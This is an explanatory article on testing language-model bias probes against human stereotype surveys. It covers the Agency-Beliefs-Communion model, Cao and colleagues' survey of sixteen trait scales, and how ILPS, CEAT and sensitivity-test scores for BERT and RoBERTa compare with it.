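# Testing language-model bias probes against human stereotypes with the Agency-Beliefs-Communion model

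## What is being checked, and what is the Agency-Beliefs-Communion model?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. It also learns associations between social groups and personal traits, some of which are stereotypes. A bias probe is a procedure that measures which attributes a model associates with which groups. For most probes, the designer chooses sets of words in advance, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones, and tests whether the model associates one set more strongly with a given group. The result is a group-trait association, a number for the strength of that link. *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses no preset list and instead identifies the words from a model's errors on multiple-choice questions.

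Either kind of probe needs evidence that its results reflect stereotypes. Many probes use first names to signal a group, and a model may treat two sets of names differently only because one set is rarer in its training text, or because the software splits rare names into more pieces. An and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found such effects. Their own probe also tracked 443 words, enough for some differences to appear by chance. A significance test accounts for chance, but it can't show whether a difference comes from a stereotype or from how rare the names are and how they are split. Bommasani and Liang, in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that no measure of social bias has yet gained widespread trust, and that the evidence for distrusting the existing ones is growing.

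One remedy is to look for convergent validity, which means checking whether a measure agrees with a different measure of the same thing. For a bias probe, that other measure is usually a survey of people. Models learn from human writing, so a working probe should recover at least some of the stereotypes that people report.

For example, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, asked people in the United States how American society views various groups. On a scale from 0 (powerless) to 100 (powerful), women averaged 46.8 and men 81.4. An and colleagues kept only the ordering, in which women rank lower than men on power. If a probe links women's names to words near the powerless end and men's names to words near the powerful end, it gives the same ordering as the survey. A person must first code any freely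 found words by assigning each one to a scale and to one end of it. For instance, all three of An and colleagues' coders assigned "brutal" to the threatening end of the threatening-benevolent scale.

A single agreement like this is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce it half the time. The test needs many groups and many scales. It helps if the scales don't come from the probe designer's own hunches, and social psychology offers more than one set.

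### The stereotype content model

The best-known candidate is the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. Its two dimensions are warmth, which is whether a group's members seem likely to help or to harm, and competence, which is whether they seem able to carry out their intentions. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues summarise the typical findings in *Navigating the Social World*. In most societies, people see the middle class as both warm and competent, and homeless people and refugees as neither. Many groups receive a mixed stereotype. For example, elderly people seem warm but incompetent, and rich people seem competent but cold. The model also predicts that competing with others for resources or values makes a group seem colder, and that high status makes it seem more competent. Researchers have found the pattern in about 50 countries.

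The psychologist Alex Koch and several co-authors accepted that warmth and competence matter but doubted that people use these two dimensions unprompted. Koch's (2016) dissertation, *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology*, which contains the full studies, illustrates this doubt with an example about cars. If researchers ask people to rate cars only on top speed and number of airbags, they can plot every car on those two axes, but they won't learn which features people notice for themselves. Most studies of the stereotype content model had asked only about warmth, competence and closely related matters. Some had also prompted participants with "ethnicity, race, gender, occupation, ability" when asking them to name groups, which favours certain kinds of group.

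### Sorting groups without naming the dimensions

Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) proposed the alternative in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, which reported seven studies with 4,451 participants. They collected judgments of similarity and inferred the dimensions behind them.

In the first study, 213 Americans each listed 40 social groups without being given examples. Eighty groups, among them whites, Democrats, the poor, atheists, nerds and rednecks, each appeared on more than a tenth of the lists. Another 843 people each rated a random 80 of the 3,160 possible pairs of these groups on a nine-point scale from very similar to very dissimilar, which gave about 21 ratings per pair. The instructions didn't define "similar", so each person had to decide how to compare the groups. For example, someone thinking of competence would rate lawyers as similar to nurses and very different from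 maids, while someone thinking of warmth might rate lawyers as similar to maids and nurses as different from both.

A statistical technique called multidimensional scaling then turned the average ratings into a map, on which similar groups lie close together. Such a map has no labels on its axes. To find labels, Koch and the co-authors had 620 further people rate the groups on 24 candidate trait scales, which they had picked partly by inspecting the map and partly from existing theories. They then looked for scales that rose and fell together. Sixteen of the 24 fell cleanly into three clusters:

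- Agency: perceived power and socioeconomic success.
- Beliefs: perceived place between conservative and progressive.
- Communion: perceived warmth and trustworthiness.

The last step was to draw a line through the centre of the map and rotate it until the groups' positions along it matched their ratings on a cluster as closely as possible. The best line had a correlation of 0.90 for beliefs and 0.72 for agency, but only 0.23 for communion, which chance could explain. Communion was instead correlated with closeness to the centre, at 0.41. Groups near the centre, average in both agency and beliefs, tended to score high on communion, while groups at the edges, such as managers, homeless people, punks and religious people, scored low. These results underlie the Agency-Beliefs-Communion (ABC) model's claim that people organise groups first by agency and then by beliefs, and that communion emerges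 from a group's position on those two.

The result was similar under a different procedure, in which 131 people arranged group names on a computer screen by dragging similar groups near each other. Agency and beliefs both fitted a straight line at 0.81, while communion fitted at 0.18. The result was less clear with German participants and German groups. Communion fitted a straight line at 0.46 there, though its link with the centre of the map was also stronger (0.75). Koch concedes that the two-dimensional map from the first study fell short of the usual standard of fit, so people were probably using something besides agency and beliefs.

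### The sixteen trait scales

Later work on language models adopted the sixteen surviving scales. The table lists them in their 2016 wording, with the low end of each scale first. The loading shows how closely a scale's ratings tracked its cluster in the first study, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Dimension | Trait scale | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | powerless – powerful | 0.940 |
| Agency | dominated – dominating | 0.928 |
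| Agency | low status – high status | 0.924 |
| Agency | poor – wealthy | 0.905 |
| Agency | unconfident – confident | 0.873 |
| Agency | unassertive – competitive | 0.808 |
| Beliefs | traditional – modern | 0.964 |
| Beliefs | religious – science-oriented | 0.855 |
| Beliefs | conventional – alternative | 0.819 |
| Beliefs | conservative – liberal | 0.815 |
| Communion | untrustworthy – trustworthy | 0.953 |
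| Communion | dishonest – sincere | 0.936 |
| Communion | repellent – likable | 0.913 |
| Communion | threatening – benevolent | 0.910 |
| Communion | cold – warm | 0.909 |
| Communion | egoistic – altruistic | 0.790 |

The wording varies slightly between papers. Some use "dominant" instead of "dominating", and a later paper by the model's proponents has "assertive" instead of "competitive", which changes the meaning.

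The high loadings mean that raters mostly describe the groups they call wealthy as powerful and high in status too, so a probe that orders two groups correctly on one of these scales will tend to do so on the others. Sixteen matches are therefore much weaker evidence than sixteen independent matches would be. Some scales are also related to a second dimension. Raters tended to see powerful groups as somewhat more conservative and more egoistic.

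*A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) presents the ABC model as a direct descendant of the stereotype content model, with beliefs added as a third dimension. This summary omits that Koch and the co-authors dropped the scale "incompetent – competent", along with "unintelligent – smart", "unable – skillful" and five others, because none of the eight belonged clearly to one cluster. Agency in the ABC model refers to standing and force. In Koch's example, a janitor may be very smart and highly skilled but still lack status and wealth.

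### Why people agree less about warmth

Proponents of the two models disagreed openly about warmth. Fiske's camp held that it was the primary dimension, while Koch's found that people did not use it spontaneously at all. Members of both camps then designed studies together, which Koch, Imhoff and colleagues published in 2020 as *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*. The paper reports eight studies with 2,356 participants. In the first four, 715 raters from the United States, Germany, the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and South Africa judged groups from their own societies.

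The collaborators suspected that averaging scores across raters had hidden differences that individual raters saw between groups. If one rater gives men 0 and women 100 for warmth, and another gives the reverse, both groups average 50 and appear not to differ, even though each rater sees a large difference. So they had every rater score every group twice on the same dimension, which let them separate differences between groups that raters agree on, stable differences that are personal to one rater, and inconsistency in a rater's scores.

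Across the four countries, differences between groups that raters agreed on made up 45% of the variation in agency ratings and 37% in beliefs ratings, but only 12% in communion ratings. Personal differences rose in the same order, from 32% to 36% to 48%. Among the American raters, whose judgments matter most for a test of English-language models, agreed differences made up 55%, 46% and 16%. The one clear exception was Tamil Nadu, where most of the groups were castes and raters agreed little about beliefs (13%) as well as communion.

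Koch and colleagues' explanation is that people find a group warm when it seems similar to themselves. In the fifth study, 291 Americans rated 42 groups and themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, a group's estimated communion was 3.2 when the rater placed the group at the opposite end of the beliefs scale from themselves, and 5.7 when the rater placed both at the same point. Similarity in agency had a smaller effect. Similarity in beliefs could affect communion or the reverse, so the sixth study, with 961 participants, varied which of the two people considered first. Some named groups they did not belong to, ranging from "downright traditional" to "downright modern", and then rated the groups' communion. Others began with trustworthy and untrustworthy groups and then rated the groups' beliefs. Similarity in beliefs and communion influenced each other, but the effect of similarity on communion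 was stronger.

When the collaborators analysed similarity judgments for each person instead of averaging them, they found that people do use communion spontaneously, together with agency and beliefs. Proponents of the ABC model accepted warmth as a dimension, and proponents of the stereotype content model accepted beliefs.

The six communion scales are a less reliable standard for checking probes than the other ten. Raters disagree about warmth, so a different mix of raters could reverse the order of two groups' average scores. Contradicting the survey on "cold – warm" is therefore weaker evidence against a probe than contradicting it on "poor – wealthy", and matching the survey on warmth is weaker evidence in the probe's favor.

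### Six dimensions, and the choice of sixteen scales

Psychologists from several camps have since moved towards a common scheme. *Dimensions of stereotypes about groups* (Yzerbyt, Koch and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, lists six dimensions in common use. Warmth, or communion, splits into morality and friendliness, and competence, or agency, splits into ability and assertiveness. The other two are status and beliefs, which locate a group in the social and political structure. The sixteen scales cover five of the six dimensions. For example, "dishonest – sincere" belongs to morality, "cold – warm" to friendliness, "unconfident – confident" to assertiveness and "poor – wealthy" to status. Ability has no scale of its own, so a coder who meets the word "intelligent" must either leave it out or stretch another scale to fit it. Psychologists have not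 settled on a single model, and *Group stereotypes* (Koch, Woitzel and colleagues, 2026) still reviews several dimensional models together.

Language-model researchers nevertheless had good reasons to choose the ABC model, including the number of groups it covers. Koch, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2020), in *Social evaluation*, classify the stereotype content model as a theory of how people judge several groups and the ABC model as a theory of how they judge many. A probe can easily test dozens of groups, and Cao and colleagues wanted to compare groups by gender, race, religion, occupation, age, disability, politics and nationality within one framework. They chose the ABC model because its designers had selected traits for how well they distinguish groups.

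The scales can also be used for groups that nobody has studied, because an adjective such as "powerful" or "sincere" can describe any group. Benchmarks built from whole sentences need new sentences for each new group, because a stereotype about one nationality seldom makes sense for another. Using adjectives let Cao and colleagues extend their measurements to people who belong to two groups at once, for whom few lists of stereotypes exist.

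Their third argument was that the sixteen scales are near-exhaustive. The 2016 studies support a narrower claim. Koch and co-authors later asked participants to give their own labels to the directions on the maps, and found no label that pointed to a dimension missing from their 24 candidates. That is evidence about the broad dimensions people use to sort groups, but it leaves out most of what a particular stereotype contains. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A scale can record that people find a group repellent, but it cannot capture a stereotype as specific as that of the angry Black woman.

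## How were human stereotypes measured on the sixteen trait scales?

Cao and colleagues surveyed people to get human scores on the same scales they used to test language models. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid each one $2.00 for about ten minutes' work. After reading a consent form and instructions, each participant scored five groups on all sixteen trait scales. Each scale had a slider that ran from 0 at one adjective to 100 at its opposite. Each group had its own page, and participants could not go back to earlier pages.

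The survey covered 25 groups: five each for race or ethnicity, gender, religion, and social or economic position, plus two age groups and three disability groups. Cao and colleagues also scored models on 14 nationalities and two political parties but collected no human ratings for them, so probe results for groups such as Mexicans or Republicans can't be checked against the survey.

The fifth group each participant rated was a repeat of one of the first four, included to check consistency. Each person therefore rated only four different groups, so the ratings for any two groups come mostly from different people. If groups were assigned at random, only two or three raters scored both women and men. A rater who habitually moves sliders towards the ends will then shift one group's average without affecting the other's.

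### Asking about society's view

The question began "As viewed by American society, (while my own opinions may differ)" and then asked where the group stood between two adjectives. The instructions also stated, "we are not interested in your personal beliefs". Cao and colleagues chose this wording to reduce social-desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that others will find acceptable. For example, someone who would not admit to finding Muslims threatening may still report that American society does.

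The wording also suits the purpose because a model learns from text by many people, so a rater's estimate of the general view is a better comparison for the model's associations than the rater's own opinion. But raters have to guess at that view. A few told the researchers that they felt unqualified to speak for others, and Cao and colleagues concede that many rounds of rewording did not solve the problem. Raters who are unsure what society thinks may fall back on their own opinions or those of friends and family.

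Raters may also picture different people when they read the same group name. Cao and colleagues suspect that someone scoring "men" may have straight white men in mind, because people seldom mention characteristics they take for granted. They expect the same effect in language models, since the training text omits those characteristics too. If so, a probe's scores for "men" could match the survey's even though both describe only some men.

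### Three checks on the answers

Survey researchers often catch careless participants with questions that have a known right answer, or by looking for people who disagree with everyone else. Neither method works for stereotypes, because no answer is correct and disagreement may be genuine. Cao and colleagues used three other checks, and warned participants about them in advance:

1. After the first group, participants had to name the group they had just scored.
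2. After the second group, they had to name one trait they had marked high and one they had marked low.
3. At the end, they scored one of their earlier groups again, and the researchers discarded anyone whose two sets of answers agreed less than 80%.

Of 247 participants, 133 met the standard and 114 did not, but all were paid. The researchers collected ratings until every group had 20 that met the standard, for a total of 500. This is roughly the number that 133 people would produce by rating four groups each.

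A failure rate of 46% is a good reason to have checks, but the third check may also have removed some honest participants. An attentive participant with no firm idea of how Americans see Buddhists could easily give different answers the second time. The accepted ratings may therefore come disproportionately from people with settled impressions, which would make stereotypes look more stable than they are. Cao and colleagues also don't report how close two slider positions had to be to count as agreeing, so readers can't easily judge how strict the 80% threshold was.

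The participants came from 26 states, were split almost equally between men and women, and roughly matched the US census in racial make-up. More than 96% were aged 40 or under, so the survey's ratings of elderly people reflect almost entirely what younger adults believe society thinks of them.

### What an average hides

To compare people with a model, Cao and colleagues averaged the ratings for each group on each scale. They warn that this discards a lot of information. An average of 50 can come from an even split between 0 and 100, and a mild stereotype that most people recognise can produce the same average as a strong one that only a few recognise.

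The published tables contain averages but no measure of spread, so readers can't tell these cases apart. This matters most for communion, the dimension on which raters agree least. White raters' averages for women fall between 50 and 54 on four of the six communion scales. Those raters may have thought society sees women as neither egoistic nor altruistic, or they may have been sharply divided.

### Scores by race and gender of the rater

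Cao and colleagues printed scores for only four of the 25 groups, and split them by the race and gender of the raters. The table gives the average from white raters first, then the average from Black raters. Lower scores are closer to the first adjective in each pair.

| Trait scale | Women | Men | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| powerless – powerful | 46.8 / 61.0 | 81.4 / 93.0 | 80.7 / 73.8 | 37.1 / 56.6 |
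| low status – high status | 44.9 / 67.8 | 76.3 / 86.0 | 78.6 / 74.3 | 25.5 / 49.3 |
| dominated – dominant | 34.3 / 56.0 | 84.8 / 94.0 | 72.6 / 72.5 | 26.3 / 55.3 |
| poor – wealthy | 55.2 / 59.0 | 67.7 / 91.0 | 76.6 / 76.8 | 28.8 / 40.6 |
| unconfident – confident | 57.3 / 82.3 | 78.3 / 85.0 | 77.4 / 69.7 | 54.7 / 75.9 |
| unassertive – competitive | 53.8 / 54.0 | 75.5 / 57.0 | 79.3 / 80.5 | 49.9 / 76.3 |
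| traditional – modern | 61.8 / 64.8 | 53.3 / 67.0 | 60.8 / 80.3 | 31.7 / 53.7 |
| religious – science-oriented | 59.9 / 35.5 | 56.1 / 65.0 | 52.8 / 81.8 | 27.0 / 21.7 |
| conventional – alternative | 55.3 / 66.0 | 46.7 / 62.0 | 47.1 / 52.5 | 44.2 / 57.9 |
| conservative – liberal | 61.7 / 71.3 | 40.8 / 82.0 | 43.0 / 71.5 | 56.8 / 67.7 |
| untrustworthy – trustworthy | 52.2 / 78.5 | 50.9 / 57.0 | 58.2 / 62.8 | 29.9 / 46.9 |
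| dishonest – sincere | 52.4 / 78.5 | 45.3 / 61.0 | 56.6 / 62.3 | 37.4 / 42.7 |
| cold – warm | 53.8 / 87.5 | 42.3 / 66.0 | 56.8 / 50.7 | 53.0 / 58.3 |
| threatening – benevolent | 64.3 / 78.3 | 39.7 / 38.0 | 54.2 / 35.5 | 31.4 / 49.7 |
| repellent – likable | 65.5 / 85.0 | 59.7 / 59.0 | 59.1 / 49.3 | 40.3 / 62.1 |
| egoistic – altruistic | 50.1 / 80.8 | 42.8 / 77.0 | 50.6 / 59.8 | 47.5 / 39.6 |

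The standard example of an ordering, power scores of 46.8 for women and 81.4 for men, therefore comes from white raters alone. Black raters gave both groups higher scores but also rated men above women.

White and Black raters agree that society sees white people as more powerful, higher in status, more dominant and wealthier than Black people, but they disagree about how much. Black raters placed Black people 12 to 29 points higher than white raters did on all six agency scales.

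On other scales the order reverses. White raters saw Black people as more threatening than white people, placing them at 31.4 and 54.2 on "threatening – benevolent", where a lower score means more threatening. Black raters saw white people as more threatening, with averages of 35.5 for white people and 49.7 for Black people. The two sets of raters order white and Black people differently on six of the sixteen scales, three of them in communion. On those six, a probe that matches one set of raters will contradict the other, so the test result depends on whose averages the researcher uses.

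Raters all answered a question about American society as a whole, so their race should not have affected their answers. They may have let their own opinions influence their answers, or based their estimates on different parts of American society. Too few people may also have contributed to some of these averages for the differences to mean much.

### How few people stand behind the splits

About 15% of the participants were Black, or roughly 20 of the 133 who passed. Each rated four groups, so together they would have produced about 80 ratings, or three per group. Some groups may have received none from Black participants. When Cao and colleagues later compared the model with each set of raters separately, they left the entry for Black raters on Muslims blank.

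The paper doesn't report how many raters each average is based on, but the decimals offer some evidence. If the sliders recorded whole numbers, one rater's averages must be whole numbers, and two raters' averages must end in .0 or .5. Black raters' sixteen averages for men are all whole numbers. If odd and even answers were equally likely, two raters would produce that result only about once in 65,000 tries, so these averages are very probably one person's answers.

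By the same reasoning, at least four Black raters scored women, at least six scored white people and at least seven scored Black people. White men's average ratings of women all end in .0 or .5, which suggests two raters. These counts are all inferred from the published averages.

The inferred rater counts undermine Cao and colleagues' observation that women see themselves as more powerful than men see women. Among white raters, women did give women a higher average on power (48.1) than men did (37.5), but the men's average appears to come from two raters. Cao and colleagues also describe the scores for women and men as similar across white and Black raters, but the two sets of raters differ by an average of 18 points per scale when rating women and 15 when rating men, compared with 10 when rating white people.

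A rough calculation shows how much averages could differ by chance. The standard error of an average measures how far it is likely to stray because of who happened to take part. It equals the standard deviation of individual answers divided by the square root of the number of raters. Suppose that answers to a typical question have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is then 5.6 points for an average of 20 raters, 9.4 for an average of seven, and 25 for a single rater. If seven Black raters and 13 white raters scored Black people, their averages would need to differ by about 23 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The difference on "threatening – benevolent" is 18.3 points, which may reflect a real disagreement, but these data can't establish that.

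The larger differences between groups are much more reliable. The white raters' averages for women are consistent with a panel of two men and fourteen women, who with four Black raters would account for all 20 accepted ratings. Their averages for men are consistent with six men and six women. With panels of that size and the same assumed spread, a difference between women and men has to reach about 19 points to be reliable. Seven of the sixteen scales show a difference larger than that, including power (34.6 points), status (31.4) and dominance (50.5).

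By contrast, white raters scored women and men almost equally on the "untrustworthy – trustworthy" scale, at 52.2 and 50.9. The difference would disappear if one rater had scored men 16 points higher. The order also depends on the raters' gender. White women rated men as more trustworthy than women (56.2 against 52.6), while white men rated women as more trustworthy than men (49.5 against 45.7). The higher overall average for women therefore can't show whether a probe is right or wrong.

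The difference on "religious – science-oriented" is even smaller than the published averages imply. White men gave women an average of 46.0 and white women gave them 58.5, so the combined average should lie between the two, but the published figure is 59.9. Weighting the two averages by the inferred number of raters gives 56.9, which suggests that 59.9 is a misprint. Women would still rank above men, whose average is 56.1, but by less than a point.

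These problems matter because an ordering records only the direction of a difference. A 50-point gap in dominance counts the same as a one-point gap in trustworthiness, although the first would almost certainly reappear in a new survey and the second might not.

### The same survey in four languages

Much of the same team later repeated the survey in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi for *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether stereotypes from one language affect a model's output in another. The participants were current or former residents of the United States, Russia, China and India, and native speakers translated the survey.

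Participants again rated how society views each group, with the country's name in the question changed to match. The sliders ran from -50 to 50 this time. The main change was that participants chose which groups to rate by marking at least four they knew, so they didn't have to guess about unfamiliar groups. None of the 34 accepted English-language raters marked VDV soldiers, a well-known Russian military unit, and none of the 76 Russian and Hindi raters marked the Hui, a Muslim minority in China. The disadvantage is that people who know a group well, including its members, may see it differently from the rest of society.

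The three checks were the same as in the 2022 survey, and the pass rate was nearly identical. Of 286 participants, 151 passed: 34 in English, 36 in Russian, 41 in Chinese and 40 in Hindi. The researchers required only five accepted ratings per group in each language, compared with 20 in 2022, so their averages are less precise. For groups specific to one country, they required the five ratings only in that country's language.

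The researchers compared countries using Pearson correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Across all groups, the correlation ranged from 0.48 between Russian and Hindi to 0.65 between Russian and Chinese. Because there were so few raters, chance differences between panels will have lowered these correlations, so the real agreement between countries is probably somewhat higher. However, about 39% of the participants outside the United States said they occasionally read American media, which may have brought their answers closer to American ones.

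Agreement between languages varied greatly by group. The correlation for every pair of languages was at least 0.78 for men and 0.71 for Muslims. For immigrants, it was 0.74 between English and Russian but only 0.10 between English and Chinese. Cao and colleagues attribute the favourable view in China to most immigrants there being highly qualified professionals, whereas immigrants to Russia mostly come from poorer neighbouring countries. A probe of a model's Chinese associations could therefore be accurate about immigrants and still disagree with American ratings.

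The researchers had sorted the 30 groups by how similar they expected the stereotypes to be across countries. *Towards Effective and Inclusive AI* (Cao, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that covers the same survey, reports an average correlation of 0.60 for groups expected to attract similar stereotypes everywhere, 0.50 for groups found in all four countries but expected to attract different ones, and 0.26 for groups specific to one country. The first two averages are close, and the prediction was wrong for some groups. The researchers had expected similar stereotypes of women, for example, but the correlation was 0.55 between English and Russian, 0.03 between Russian and Hindi, and -0.21 between Chinese and Hindi.

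Two of the trait scales also changed between the surveys. Cao and colleagues replaced "religious – science-oriented" with "religious – non-religious", and "conventional – alternative" with "irrational – rational". The first change is modest, although a person can be non-religious without caring about science. The second produces a different scale, because a group can seem both conventional and rational. That leaves fourteen scales for direct comparison between the surveys, and only two of them, "conservative – liberal" and "traditional – modern", measure beliefs.

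## Do scores for preset trait words match the survey?

Cao and colleagues compared their survey with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both are masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks in sentences. Given "Women are ___", they assign a probability to every word in their vocabulary. They date from 2018 and 2019, are tiny by current standards and cannot hold a conversation, so their results are now of historical interest. The comparison is still useful because it covers all 25 surveyed groups and all sixteen trait scales.

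The researchers scored the 32 adjectives at the ends of the scales directly, so nobody had to code freely found words, as An and colleagues did. A group's score on a scale is the difference between its scores for the two adjectives:

score of women on "powerless – powerful" = S(women, powerful) − S(women, powerless)

S stands for any measure of how strongly the model links a group to a word. Cao and colleagues tried three measures, two from earlier research and one of their own. They also tried averaging in near-synonyms, such as "forceful" and "formidable" for "powerful", but returned to the single adjectives when this did not improve the match with the survey.

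### Increased log probability

The obvious measure is the probability of "powerful" in "Women are ___". The trouble is that some words are likely after any group's name. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, dealt with this by dividing by a prior, the word's probability when the rest of the sentence gives no relevant information. Their measure is the increased log probability score (ILPS). In Cao and colleagues' version, for a group g and a trait t, it is:

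ILPS(g, t) = log [ P(t in "g are ___") ÷ P(t in "___ are ___") ]

In the second sentence the group is blank too. A positive score means that naming the group makes the trait more likely. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Adjective | P in "Women are ___" | P with the group blank | Ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| powerful | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| powerless | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 3 | 1.10 |

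The scale score is 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.69, which places women towards the powerless end. "Powerful" is still 20 times as likely as "powerless" in the sentence about women, but it is 40 times as likely when the sentence names no group, so the score is negative.

Kurita and colleagues blanked out the group instead of the trait. To link men with programming, they compared the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer" with its probability when "programmer" is blank too. If a model's probabilities were fully consistent with each other, blanking the group and blanking the trait would give the same score. A masked model's predictions for different blanks need not be consistent, so evidence for one version does not fully apply to the other.

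Both models split uncommon words, including some of the adjectives, into pieces, but the original software for ILPS scores only one piece. If a model splits "unassertive" into "un" and "assertive", scoring only the last piece would measure the opposite trait. Cao and colleagues therefore added a corrected version, which multiplies the probability of the first piece by the probability of each later piece given the ones before it.

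### Distance between embeddings

A language model represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The same word has a different embedding in each sentence. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), used in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020), treats words as associated if their embeddings point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

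Guo and Caliskan wanted to avoid artificial sentences, so they drew real ones from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. Their original formula compares two groups. Cao and colleagues changed it to score one group at a time, using 1,000 random Reddit sentences for each word:

CEAT(g, A, B) = [ average cos(g, A) − average cos(g, B) ] ÷ standard deviation of all the cosines

A and B are the adjectives at opposite ends of the scale. CEAT has no score for Hispanic, Asian, non-binary or autistic people, because Cao and colleagues found no mention of those groups in the Reddit data.

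Earlier work had already given some reason to doubt this approach. Kurita and colleagues ran five standard bias tests on BERT, including one for whether it links men with careers and women with family. They found no significant bias in any of the five using cosine similarity, but significant bias in all five using their own log-probability measure.

### The sensitivity test

Cao and colleagues' own measure, the sensitivity test (SeT), is based on the idea that two words can be equally unlikely for different reasons. A model may give a low probability to "competent" after "Blind people are" and to "kind" after "Men are". Its training data probably contains far fewer sentences about blind people, so changing the first prediction might take far fewer new examples than changing the second. SeT is meant to capture this difference by measuring how much the model would have to change before the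 trait became its top prediction.

The calculation uses only the model's last layer. When the model reaches the blank, it has condensed the sentence into a list of numbers, h. The last layer is a table of weights, A, with one row for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying a word's row by h gives that word's raw score, and higher raw scores become higher probabilities. SeT keeps h fixed and looks for the nearest table A′ in which the trait wins:

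Δ(h, t) = the smallest ‖A′ − A‖² for which t's raw score beats every other word's by at least 1

SeT(g, t) = −log [ Δ(h with the group named, t) ÷ Δ(h with the group blank, t) ]

The paper's formula for SeT has no minus sign, but according to the text, SeT uses the negative distance. A high score therefore means that naming the group leaves the trait closer to being the word the model chooses.

The researchers knew of no simple formula for the smallest change, so they used an iterative method that co-author Hal Daumé III had described in a 2017 blog post, *column squishing for multiclass updates*. The post gives an example with three competing labels, whose raw scores are 0.90, 2.26 and 0.26. The smallest change that makes the third label win by 1 raises it to 1.81 and lowers both of the others to 0.81. Making the first label win by 1 takes a smaller change, in which the first rises to 2.08,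 the second falls to 1.08, and the third stays where it is. The size of the change is the sum of the squared differences in the scores, divided by the squared length of h. Before that division, it is about 4.5 for the third label and 2.8 for the first.

The algebra in the post implies that SeT depends only on the raw scores at the blank and the length of h. SeT does account for competition between words, since a trait with a probability of one in a thousand needs a larger change if one word has most of the remaining probability than if many words share it. But the calculation does not count training examples, and Cao and colleagues did not check whether SeT tracks how often a model has seen a group. For adjectives split into several pieces, they used the highest SeT score of any piece.

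### Choosing the sentences

ILPS and SeT both need a template, a sentence with slots for the group and the trait, and the choice of template affects the result. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020), a study of gender bias in BERT, warned that a template's words influence the probabilities. In an example from Guo and Caliskan, BERT completed "Men excel in ___" with "science" and "Women excel in ___" with "sports", but completed "is known for his/her ___" with "wit" for both the man and the woman.

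Cao and colleagues wrote 34 templates that varied in grammar and meaning. They included singular and plural statements, questions ("Why are immigrants ___?"), and sentences expressing a belief or a social expectation. To choose among them, the researchers ran a pilot with four randomly picked groups (Asian people, Black people, Hispanic people and immigrants). They averaged five survey ratings for each group, then kept the one or two templates whose scores best matched those averages. The best matches came from sentences such as "That immigrant is ___" for RoBERTa, and "All immigrants are ___" and "Immigrants should be ___" for BERT.

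This procedure fits the probe to the survey that is supposed to test it. Cao and colleagues limited themselves to two templates to reduce this risk, but that still left nearly 600 possible choices, judged on only 64 averages (four groups on sixteen scales). By a rough calculation, a template unrelated to the survey would typically score within 0.09 of zero on Kendall's tau, their measure of agreement, and the best of 34 such templates would reach about 0.18 if they were independent. The true figure is lower because many of the wordings are nearly identical, but the winning templates scored only 0.12 to 0.28 in the pilot.

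Newer work has found similar problems in more recent models. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) offers a grid of 360 contexts for testing a model and concludes that bias scores from a single fixed condition may not generalise. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) analysed 3,528 measurements of paraphrased stereotypes in several models and languages. The type of bias explained 10.4% of the variation in strength, the language 6.1% and the model 4.4%. Almost 65% remained unexplained after the analysis allowed for combinations of the three.

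### Two measures of agreement

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at every possible pair of items:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

White raters, for example, gave men 84.8 for dominance, 81.4 for power, 67.7 for wealth and 42.3 for warmth. If a model's scores put power above dominance but kept the rest of the order, five of the six trait pairs would match, and tau would be (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

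This example ranks scales rather than groups. Cao and colleagues do the same for each group, ranking the sixteen scales by the group's score in the survey and again by its score in the model. An and colleagues' orderings compare two groups on one scale. Correcting for the prior, as ILPS and SeT do, shifts every group's score on a scale by the same amount, so it can change whether men's power score ranks above their warmth score, but not which of two groups ranks higher on power. CEAT has no such correction, which may be one reason for its weak results.

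Cao and colleagues seem to have computed the overall tau by ranking all the group-scale scores together, since their overall figures differ slightly from the averages of the group figures.

The other measure, precision at 3, uses only the model's strongest associations. For each group, it takes the three scales with the highest model scores and counts how many have a survey average above 50. It then takes the three with the lowest scores and counts how many have a survey average below 50. The result is the share of correct picks, averaged over all groups.

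Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure. If a group's survey average is above 50 on 80% of the scales, random picks will be right 80% of the time at the top and 20% of the time at the bottom, which averages to 0.5. Women are close to this example, since white raters put them below 50 on only three scales. SeT on RoBERTa got all three of its top picks for women right and all three of its bottom picks wrong, so its correct top picks are no evidence that it captured stereotypes of women.

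### The overall results

The table gives tau for all 25 groups, tau without the four groups that Cao and colleagues used to choose templates, and precision at 3 for all groups.

| Measure | Model | Tau, all groups | Tau without pilot groups | Precision at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAT | RoBERTa | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.500 |
| CEAT | BERT | 0.111 | 0.123 | 0.587 |
| ILPS | RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.142 | 0.620 |
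| ILPS | BERT | 0.094 | 0.071 | 0.533 |
| Corrected ILPS | RoBERTa | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.653 |
| Corrected ILPS | BERT | 0.015 | −0.007 | 0.560 |
| SeT | RoBERTa | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.653 |
| SeT | BERT | 0.116 | 0.093 | 0.613 |

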